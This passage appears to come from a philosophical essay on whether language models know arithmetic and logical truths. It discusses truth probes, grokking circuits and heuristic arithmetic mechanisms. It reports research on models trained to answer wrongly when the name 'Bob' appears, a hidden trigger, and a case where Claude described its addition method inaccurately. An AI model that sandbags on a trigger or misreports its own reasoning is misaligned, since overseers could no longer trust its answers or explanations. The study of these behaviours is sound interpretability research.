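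Coherence is the criterion that matters most for logical truths. Herrmann and Levinstein want full beliefs to be "logically consistent or near enough", and degrees of belief to roughly obey the laws of probability. Taken strictly, those laws require certainty in every tautology and equal confidence in all logically equivalent sentences, so no finite system could comply. They don't expect perfect coherence from models, since people don't achieve it either. In their view, more coherence makes it more useful to speak of beliefs, but they set no threshold.

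The requirement about rephrasing raises a harder problem. A model shouldn't give very different answers to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both sentences express the same state of affairs. Herrmann and Levinstein also give an arithmetical example, "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". If sentences express the same state of affairs whenever they are true in the same possible cases, then "391 is composite" is a rephrasing of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a coherent model would have to treat the two alike. Herrmann and Levinstein surely don't intend this, but to exclude it they need a rule for when two sentences have the same content, and fine-grained standards have struggled to provide one.

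How demanding a coherence test is depends on which logical consequences it includes. Suppose a probe reads our model's confidence as 0.7 that 391 is prime and 0.3 that it is not, which add up to 1, as they should. Suppose the probe also gives 0.7 to "391 is prime and Paris is in France" and near certainty to "17 times 23 is 391". The model would pass every test that uses only "and" and "not". Its incoherence appears only if we also test whether "17 times 23 is 391" is compatible with "391 is prime", which takes a step of arithmetic.

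### What tests of the criteria have found

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria, using linear probes on a model's overall activations and on individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In large models, the probes distinguished true from false statements well. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data also found a direction for truth that stayed the same across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

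This is good evidence that some internal states play part of the role of beliefs. But a model could do very well on accuracy, uniformity and use while failing to draw simple conclusions, so the moderate result for coherence is the most relevant to logical knowledge.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. They trained some probes on sentences about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and others on arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52 and (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Half the equations in each set were false.

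A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes on early layers identified true sentences about cities almost perfectly, but probes for arithmetic scored well only on much later layers. This makes sense if the network can look up where Paris is but has to calculate 37 + 15.

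The early results for cities were misleading, though. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on sentences like "Paris is not in Australia". It had apparently learned something that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence, so whether a truth probe passes this coherence test can depend on the layer.

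The results also gave some evidence of uniformity between arithmetic and ordinary facts. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation equations scored 0.96 on average on simple sentences about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. The direction that separates correct sums from incorrect ones also picks out the right country for Paris, so it is hard to explain as tracking only features of numerals.

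But the probes did much worse on longer calculations. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation equations. When the model was asked whether the statement was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new ones. Counting caused a similar problem. On statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57.

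Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model is recalling facts, and break down when it has to compute and store intermediate results. Their probes read the activations at the end of the statement, before the model has written anything. A model that could write out 37 + 15 = 52, then 12 − 8 = 4, then 52/4 = 13 might have no trouble. So the results concern what these models know within a single pass, which allows very little computation. They also note that a model might encode truth in a form that a linear probe can't read, that longer calculations make longer sentences, and that they didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. They didn't test large models or models trained to reason.

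Even the good scores for single operations may overstate how much the models computed. The researchers made false equations by changing the right answer by 1 to 10 in either direction, and only a change of exactly 10 preserves the last digit of a sum or product. A network that computed only the last digit would therefore detect about nine in ten false additions and multiplications. Testing the probes on errors of 10, 20 or 30 would show whether the network had computed more than that.

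*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence of logical structure: probes trained only on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of them, and consistent truth directions appeared in capable models but not in weaker ones. It didn't test whether the models used these directions. Recognising that "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" is true also requires much less computation than recognising that 391 is composite.

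### Searching for truth without an answer key

All these probes learn from statements already labelled true or false. A computer can supply the labels for arithmetic, but nobody can yet label an open conjecture, and we might like to ask the model about one. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels during training. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

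The method takes pairs such as "391 is composite" and "391 is not composite". The researchers first adjust the activations so that the probe can't simply detect which half of the pair contains "not". The probe then gives the two sentences probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second part, the probe could give 0.5 to everything and receive no penalty. With it, the penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.09 for 0.7 and 0.3, and zero for 1 and 0. The probe is therefore trained to find a property that one sentence in each pair clearly has and the other clearly lacks.

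Truth is such a property, but there are many others. Herrmann and Levinstein give two examples: whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and whether it is both true and easy to verify online. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. An arithmetical example is the answer you would give if you looked only at a number's last digit. For 391 you would answer "not composite", since most numbers up to 100 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime. For 390 you would answer "composite". This last-digit answer always reverses when we negate the sentence, and it is often right, but a probe that found it would not have found the model's view of the truth.

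The formula also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood gets the same score as one that does the reverse. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that its tests of unsupervised methods used labels to decide which end of the scale counted as true.

*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), a companion paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, tested this method along with Azaria and Mitchell's probes. Neither worked reliably when the researchers rephrased sentences using negation.

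One could add further requirements, for example that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A. For ordinary facts, no number of logical requirements will be enough to identify the truth, because a complete description of a world in which Paris is in Italy can be consistent. Logical truths are the same in every possible world. If we test only arithmetic and require the probe's answers to be true together in some possible world, only the correct answers qualify. But checking this completely would mean settling every arithmetical question in the test. If we check only a few requirements, the false answer that 391 is prime can still pass.

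### Models trained to give false answers

To test whether a probe detects what a model has worked out or what it is about to say, we need cases where the two differ. Alex Mallen and colleagues created such cases in their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Several of their twelve question sets were about arithmetic, such as addition and multiplication.

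Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes in contexts where the models answered truthfully, then applied them to questions with Bob's name. If the probes had learned to predict the model's answer, they should have made the same errors as the model. Instead, especially in the middle layers, they usually still tracked the correct answer. The best probing method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between the models' answers in truthful contexts and in Bob's, and 75 per cent on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe.

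It is reasonable to say that these models know the sums they get wrong for Bob, and that their training prevents them from giving him the right answers. They give the right answers when Bob's name is missing, and a linear probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones using their activations. A standard based only on answers would imply that they don't know these sums.

We can't assume the same about ordinary mistakes. A model trained to give a distorted version of the right answer may have to work out the right answer first, but a model that calls 391 prime without such training may never have found a factor.

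We could find out by training a linear probe on the model's activations for other numbers, checking that it does better than the same kind of probe trained on the digits alone, and then applying it to 391. If the probe classifies numbers like 437 and 493 correctly but classifies 391 as prime at every layer, the model has probably misclassified 391 internally too. If the probe classifies 391 as composite in the middle layers, and strengthening the corresponding activation pattern leads the model to answer correctly, the model had worked out that 391 is composite but failed to use that result.

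## Right answers by the wrong route: mechanism, memorisation and luck

A model that correctly answers "no" to "Is 391 prime?" may have factored 391, recalled a list of composite numbers from its training text, or picked a word at random. Whether it knows the answer seems to depend on which of these happened.

Suppose two programs both give the correct sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and accept no larger numbers, so their answers never differ. The table program stores all 10,000 answers and looks up the right one. The carrying program uses the method children learn at school: it adds the last digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the first digits. It has a table too, but only for the 100 sums of two single digits.

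Both programs know that 47 + 38 = 85 if it is enough to have a procedure that reliably returns the right answer within a small budget. Many people have only memorised that 7 × 8 = 56, and nobody would say that they don't know it.

It is less clear that both programs know addition. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that whether memorising is compatible with representing the world depends on what representation requires. A memorised table represents the sums if a state represents whatever it carries information about, but it may not if representation requires a robust model that the system can reason with.

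A lookup table for adding two 20-digit numbers would need about 10^40 entries, so a system that reliably adds such numbers must use another method. A table is feasible for small sums, so we have to look inside the system to find out whether it uses one.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. Suppose Ann has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while Ben has learned the names, the predicates and how to combine them. They understand the same sentences. But in Ben, a single internal state helps explain his understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. If an injury destroyed that state, he would lose all ten at once, whereas Ann could lose any one of hers and keep the rest. Evans proposed that Ben, unlike Ann, has tacit knowledge of what the name means.

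The two adding programs differ in the same way. If we delete 47 + 38 from the table program, it loses only that sum. Deleting 7 + 8 from the carrying program's small table makes it lose 199 of the 10,000 sums, all those that add a 7 to an 8 in the same column.

Martin Davies developed this idea in 1990 into an account of when a neural network knows a rule. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that tacit knowledge is meant to fall between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system with explicit knowledge of a rule contains a statement of it, as a database might. A system conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule describes, for whatever reason. For example, if every cat in a set of pictures has pointed ears and slit pupils, a network that identifies the cats conforms to both a rule about ears and one about pupils.

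W. V. Quine had asked how we could ever tell which of several rules guides a speaker who can't state any of them, if they all fit the speaker's behaviour. Davies's answer is to look for a common cause. A system tacitly knows a rule if it meets three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: its inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs and outputs fit the pattern that the rule describes, one internal mechanism is responsible for all of them.
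- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share an internal property that sets the mechanism going.

The carrying program meets all three conditions for the rule about adding 7 and 8. The table program fails the second because each of its answers has a separate cause.

### Can language models meet Davies's conditions?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, would fail the condition about syntactic structure. Such a network would represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs would have no internal property in common. Budding replies that they don't need to share an identical property. A language model first converts words into vectors (lists of numbers), and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that this similarity is enough for the network to recognise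 related inputs and process them in the same way.

Budding may be conceding too much about single words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the vector a model first assigns to a token doesn't depend on the surrounding words. "Coffee" therefore starts with the same vector in both phrases, which is the kind of shared property Davies wanted. Later layers then add the context. Budding's reply works less well for whole sentences. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" use nearly the same words, but a model should not treat them alike. Similar vectors make a common mechanism possible, but they don't show that there is one.

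Budding cites Kevin Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, described in the previous section, as evidence of a common mechanism. When they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in another city, its answers to paraphrased questions usually changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. We would expect this if one internal cause produced all the answers about where the tower is.

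Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's method had located the fact. So a successful edit doesn't show that the original answers came from the place the researchers edited. The Eiffel Tower edit also failed to carry over to questions that started from Rome instead of the tower, so any common cause covers only some of the questions about the fact. And that edit concerned a single fact, while tacit knowledge of addition would need a common cause for thousands of different truths.

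Even a system that meets the conditions may not believe the rule. Evans contrasted a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat can only avoid it, but the person can also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy. Similarly, the carrying program can use its rule to add, but not to find the mistake in a child's homework.

### Adding on a circle

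The clearest example of tacit mathematical knowledge in a network comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, we add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers train a network on about 3,830 of these sums and test it on the other 8,939. A network that had only memorised the training sums could answer at most about 30 per cent of the test sums, by treating them as training sums with the two numbers swapped.

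In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, only on modular addition. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

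Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle, so that a number a is a/113 of the way round.
2. It finds where a + b would be, using the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and a + b. The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1.
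4. It does the same on several other circles, where the numbers go round faster, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network never has to subtract 113, because going all the way round a circle does that automatically.

The model needs several circles because neighbouring numbers get almost the same score on a circle that the numbers go round only a few times. Suppose it used two circles, one that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round once and another that they go round 40 times. Three of the possible answers to 55 + 71 would then score as follows.

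| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but together they identify 13. Beckmann and Queloz report that the real network combined five such frequencies.

To confirm this account, Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the circle mechanism to measure how well the network did from memory alone, and removed everything else to test the mechanism alone. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circle mechanism, and finally lost what it had memorised, because training penalised large weights. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last stage, when the mechanism was already in place.

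For part of its training, the network had two ways to answer the sums it had seen. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only memorising and generalising circuits matter much to a network's performance on this task. Before the jump, someone who looked only at the network's answers to new sums would have concluded that it had merely memorised a table, and would have missed a mechanism for addition that had already largely formed.

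The finished network fits Davies's account very well, because each number has a fixed position on the circles and one mechanism produces all the answers. Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding", since the network has replaced a collection of facts with a rule that unifies them. On a fine-grained standard, there is a good case that the network, unlike a table, represents 55 + 71 = 13 as an instance of modular addition. But the network has the same limitation as the rat, because it can use the rule only to produce sums.

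Goldstein and Levinstein cite the experiment as evidence that language models don't merely memorise. It is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because the network had one layer and was never trained on sentences. But it does show that training a transformer only to give correct answers can produce a general method.

### When are two routes the same?

If the form of a representation matters, we need to know which differences in form count. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same sums, with some, for example, using far more frequencies than others. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. If so, the networks know addition in the same way at one level of description and in different ways at another,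 much as the copies of NETtalk had different weights but similar patterns of activation.

Researchers' findings also depend on the mathematics they use to analyse a network. Networks can learn modular multiplication too, but their weights seemed to use every available frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of an analysis designed for addition. With an analysis suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the method can be described simply as turning multiplication into addition.

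Multiplying by adding exponents works for any prime modulus. With a modulus of 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 after subtracting multiples of 7. For example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and get 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. With a modulus of 113, the network can add the exponents on circles, as in the experiment on addition.

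Before this discovery, someone might reasonably have said that the network had no compact representation of multiplication, and so didn't represent products in the right way. They would have been wrong because of how they chose to analyse the network. Failing to find a rule inside a language model is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

### A bag of heuristics

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and they seem to do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used problems that the models answered correctly in a single step, without written working.

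To find the parts of a model that mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activations with its activations on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, the important components alone accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. Most of the computation took place in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to compute the answers.

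Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of the right answer, and these effects added up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation.

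The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic on their list. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to, initially about 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign of the sudden switch to a different method seen in grokking.

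Such a model meets Davies's conditions for tacitly knowing many small rules. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a common cause of many correct subtractions. But no single mechanism covers subtraction as a whole, so the model is more like someone who knows many tricks than someone who knows how to subtract.

That conclusion calls for some caution. The researchers drew up the list of heuristics themselves and counted a neuron as a match even if it fitted a pattern only roughly, so they might have missed a simpler organisation, as earlier researchers did with multiplication. They acknowledge that human preconceptions limit this kind of work. They also point out that these models read a number such as 226 as one token. The school method needs separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might add differently.

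### How Claude adds, and how it explains its adding

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, several mechanisms work in parallel and together produce the answer, 95. One estimates that the sum is about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95.

A mixture like this can amount to an exact method. Suppose a system always gets the last digit of a sum right, and its estimate of the sum is never off by more than 4. Every other number with the same last digit is then at least 6 away from the estimate, so the nearest number with that last digit is always the correct sum. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. Whether a bag of heuristics falls short of a rule therefore depends on how accurate its parts are and how they combine.

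When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They had traced a quite different mechanism. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add in some other way. Its explanation is therefore very weak evidence of how it represents the sum.

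Claude's false explanation of its method doesn't show that it fails to know that 36 + 59 = 95. Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and a fluent speaker who states a rule wrongly can still use it correctly. The explanation might also be accurate if Claude wrote out the addition digit by digit before answering.

### Copying and inferring

In logic, too, a model can reach a right answer by the wrong route. One of the best-understood mechanisms in language models is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Beckmann and Queloz explain that one component marks each token with the token that came before it. When a token appears again, another component finds its earlier appearance and copies the token that followed. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, this helps the model continue a later "Michael" with "Jordan".

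The mechanism works for any names or words, like a rule of logic. But a looser version of it could imitate a valid inference. Given "If Ann sings, Bob dances" and "Ann sings", a system might conclude that Bob dances because those words followed "Ann sings" earlier. It would then draw the same conclusion from "Ann sings or Bob dances" and "Ann sings", which is invalid because Ann may sing without Bob dancing. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of the rule, we would need to find a mechanism that treats "if" and "or" differently, and show that disabling it damages inferences about many subjects.

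A broader experiment offers some support for a general mechanism. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated the weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised weights, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that logical reasoning doesn't depend mainly on memorised examples. The experiment doesn't show which rules the shared weights implement, or whether they partly implement shortcuts like copying.

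Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality, which often work on the same question at once. A general circuit and a crude shortcut may both contribute to one answer. It is then more useful to ask whether the mixture could easily have produced a wrong answer than whether the model knew the answer or took a shortcut, since it may have done both.

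### Two tests that every logical truth passes

Philosophers have long argued that a belief can be true by luck. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped at three yesterday, and it happens to be three now. Your belief about the time is true and you have a good reason for it, but you don't know what time it is.

Robert Nozick proposed a test in 1981, called "sensitivity", that gives the right result here: you know p only if you wouldn't believe p if it were false. Your belief about the time isn't sensitive, because if it were ten past three, the clock would still have led you to believe that it was three. Ernest Sosa and others preferred "safety", which requires that you couldn't easily have believed p when it was false. Your belief isn't safe either, because you could easily have looked at the clock ten minutes later.

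Now consider a program that decides whether numbers are prime by tossing a coin. For 391 the coin lands heads, and the program says "composite". This is as lucky as an answer can be, but it passes both tests:

- Sensitivity asks what the program would say in the nearest cases in which 391 is not composite. There are no such cases, so there is none in which it would give the wrong answer. On the standard theory of "if" sentences, that is enough to pass.
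- Safety asks whether there are nearby cases in which the program says that 391 is composite and it isn't. Again, there are none.

The same reasoning applies to any belief in a logical truth, whatever its source. The tests depend only on which cases are possible, so they have the same problem as the coarse-grained standard. If we extended sensitivity to impossible worlds, it would again be difficult to decide what else is true in a world where 391 is prime.

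Nozick knew that any belief in a necessary truth trivially passes his test. For these truths, he relied on another of his conditions, that if p were true, you would believe it. The coin-tossing program fails this condition because the coin could easily have landed tails. But a program that labels every number composite passes, since it would label 391 composite in every nearby case, even though it does nothing to check whether a number is prime.

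### Asking about similar questions

The usual repair, which Duncan Pritchard and others have defended, is to test the method as well as the belief. A system knows a logical truth only if the method it used couldn't easily have produced a false answer to the same question or a similar one. The coin-tossing program fails this test because it could easily have called 391 prime, and the program that always says "composite" fails because it gives the wrong answer for 389, which is prime.

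For a fair comparison, the similar questions have to include plenty to which the right answer is different. Only about one in 2,300 numbers with a thousand digits is prime, so the program that always says "composite" is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time on random numbers of that size. It still doesn't know that any of them is composite, just as you don't know that your lottery ticket will lose merely because the odds are against you. To test for knowledge of primality, we could use as many primes as composites, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

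Suppose our hypothetical model, which gives "No" a probability of 0.3, happens to print the right answer about 391. By the repaired test, it doesn't know the answer, because the same method would print "Yes" more than twice as often. If the probability of "No" were 0.999, chance would no longer be the problem, but the model might still print "No" for every number it doesn't recognise.

### Memorised theorems

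Suppose a model says that Fermat's Last Theorem is true because its training text said so thousands of times. Most people who know the theorem is true know it in much the same way, since very few have followed the proof. The model's claim to knowledge depends on whether recalling what people write could easily have led it to a false answer to a similar question. For famous theorems it probably couldn't, because mathematicians have checked them and texts report them accurately. The method is riskier for popular beliefs about mathematics. Many people write that 0.999… is slightly less than 1, although the two are equal, and a model that repeats the most common opinion might repeat that one.

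The method includes how the answer got into memory. If someone had filled the program's table with random numbers, and the entry for 47 + 38 happened to be 85, the program would still return 85 every time. It wouldn't know the sum, because random filling could easily have put 84 there instead. It could know the sum if the entry had come from a reliable calculator. So a memorised truth can be known, even though having a memorised table doesn't amount to knowing addition.

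A memorised proof is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears to be. Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025), in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, asked five models from 2024 to prove two textbook theorems of logic. One is that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. The prompt supplied the axioms and the rule of inference. In half the tests, they replaced the usual arrow for "implies" with a spade symbol, ♠. This doesn't change the logic, because the axioms determine how the symbol can be used.

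Replacing the arrow with a spade made a large difference to the proofs. With all 14 axioms in the prompt, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, included and correctly applied 67 per cent of the steps in a standard proof when the prompt used the arrow, but only 33 per cent when it used the spade. With the spade, the model still included 76 per cent of the steps in some form, compared with 86 per cent with the arrow. The researchers think that models recall parts of a proof from memory even when they can't follow the logic that connects them. Newer models may do far better, and the study is small, with three attempts at each prompt and one mathematician marking them. It also compared every attempt with a single standard proof.

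Even so, the result separates knowing a theorem from being able to derive it, though a correct proof seems to show both. A model can know from memory that the theorem is true, without the proof it writes being any part of the reason it knows. Its belief may be safe because textbooks are reliable, even if its ability to derive the theorem depends on seeing a familiar arrow.

### Faulty proofs

Suppose someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, since crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. By the repaired test, this person doesn't know that 16/64 is 1/4, even though this is a necessary truth.

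A language model that wrote the same steps would be harder to judge, because it may not have used them to get the answer. It might have recalled that 16 × 4 = 64 and then crossed out the sixes as a bad justification, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59. In that case, it may well know the answer. We could test this by replacing its written steps with a different mistake and letting it continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model is relying on the written steps. If it still answers 1/4, the answer probably comes from somewhere else.

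This is a version of what philosophers call the generality problem. We can describe the method behind any answer more broadly or more narrowly. The person simplifying 16/64 used the method of crossing out matching digits, which usually fails, but also the method of crossing out the sixes in 16/64, which always works. If we can describe the method however we like, we can make any correct answer count as safe.

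Studies of mechanisms can limit that choice. If one mechanism in a network produces a whole set of answers, we can treat it as the method and count the questions it handles as the similar ones. The network that adds on circles uses one mechanism for all 12,769 sums, so they all count as similar, and it gets nearly all of them right. In the table program, each entry is a separate mechanism, so we have to look at how the entries got there.

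For a bag of heuristics, the boundaries are less clear, since each sum uses a different combination of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that Llama 3 8B got right with sums it got wrong. The wrong ones involved no fewer relevant heuristics, but those heuristics promoted the correct answer slightly less on average. So the same kind of process produces both right and wrong answers, and a small difference in strength can change the result. When the model correctly answers that 226 − 68 = 158, we should therefore check sums that use many of the same neurons, such as 228 − 68 and 226 − 66. If it gets those right too, its answer was no accident, even though it has no general rule for subtraction.

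## Which standard suits which purpose

Our hypothetical model classifies 391 as prime when it must answer in one word, but finds the factors when it can write a few lines first. Whether it knows that 391 is composite depends on which standard we apply, so we need a way to choose one.

One view, which we can call monism, is that only one standard is correct and the others describe something other than knowledge. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that a monist could use. You can learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information and don't know anything. A monist might say the same about a model whose weights contain enough information to determine the correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

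Pluralists think the right standard depends on why we are attributing knowledge. Take the question of whether an accountant knows how much tax you owe. She needs to have done the sum if you are about to sign the form, but if you are still choosing an accountant, it may be enough that she can work it out by Friday.

A monist will reply that in the second case the accountant doesn't know the amount but can find it out. This is partly a dispute about words, since "knows it, given 200 tokens" and "can find it out with 200 tokens" describe the same ability. But we still have to decide which abilities and internal states matter when we accuse a model of lying, try to get information out of it, or test what it can do.

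### Matching the description to the ignorance

Halpern and Pucella say that the best way to model knowledge depends on the application. Their four approaches can often describe the same agent. To choose among them, Halpern and Pucella suggest asking why the agent fails to know something.

| Why the agent doesn't know | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| It lacks a concept | Awareness |
| It can't do the computation, and we know its algorithm | Algorithmic knowledge |
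| It can't do the computation, but its algorithm is unknown or unimportant | Awareness, or a list of known sentences |
| It has a mistaken picture of the situation | Impossible worlds |

The choice also depends on what the modeller wants to know. In one of their examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Eve is using one of a few known algorithms and her success depends on which one she uses, Alice should model the algorithms. But if Alice has no idea how Eve works and cares only whether Eve has read the message, Alice can consider some worlds in which Eve is aware of the message and others in which she isn't, and give each group a probability.

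A monist can accept all of this, because Halpern and Pucella are choosing between formal descriptions, and different descriptions can fit the same thing, just as a bus map and a sewer map can describe the same city. Halpern and Pucella's advice also rules out some descriptions. Our model can define "composite", so we would be wrong to blame its mistake about 391 on a missing concept, whatever our purpose.

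### Does the interpreter decide?

If the right standard depends on our purpose, then whether the model knows that 391 is composite seems to depend on us, even though knowledge is supposed to be a fact about the knower. A patient who asks whether a surgeon knows the anatomy of the heart expects an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking.

Pluralists can reply that our purpose determines which question we ask, but not its answer. Whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on whether a child or an adult has to carry it, but its weight is the same either way. Likewise, our purpose doesn't affect whether the model finds the factors of 391 within 200 tokens in at least 95 per cent of runs.

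This answer works for abilities, but it is less convincing for beliefs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises an old problem from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. On their approach, a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. But several incompatible sets might do this equally well. If so, according to the abstract, a "thought log" of the kind Chalmers proposes would partly record the interpreter's choices, and might be no more than an "interpreter-relative heuristic".

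Suppose a language model calls 391, 437 and 493 prime but correctly says that 91 is composite. We could say that it means the same thing by "prime" as we do and has three false beliefs. Or we could say that it uses "prime" for numbers with no factor between 1 and 15, in which case all its answers are true. The model's correct definition of "prime" counts against the second interpretation, but we could reinterpret the words in the definition too.

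The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to belief or justify strict constraints on interpretation, such as ideal rationality. Ideal rationality is a bad constraint for logical truths because an ideally rational reasoner would never believe that 391 is prime. Whenever someone made a mistake in arithmetic, we would have to look for an odd meaning that made their answer true.

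Wilder, in a blog post on the psychology of language models, also thinks we need some standard of rationality, because any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs. But he points out that people never fully meet such standards either. A better standard for our purposes is that of a reasoner with limited time, who makes more mistakes when the work is harder. If the model makes fewer errors when we give it more room for working, we can explain its errors well as those of a limited reasoner, without a special meaning of "prime". Some indeterminacy may remain, but it affects monists as much as pluralists, since both have to work out what the model believes.

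A belief might belong to the network or to one conversation. Wilder adds a third candidate, the model with a particular set of instructions. If the model outputs "391 is prime" under one set of instructions and "391 is composite" under another, it may be one incoherent believer or a system that can imitate two coherent ones.

### Lies and mistakes

Hofweber and colleagues use "lying" to mean asserting something contrary to what you believe. We can't use the coarse-grained standard to decide who is lying about mathematics, because it implies that everyone believes every mathematical truth. By that standard, any child who says that 7 × 8 is 54 is lying. Stalnaker's metalinguistic reply doesn't help if the child knows the rules of multiplication, because of the closure problem we saw earlier.

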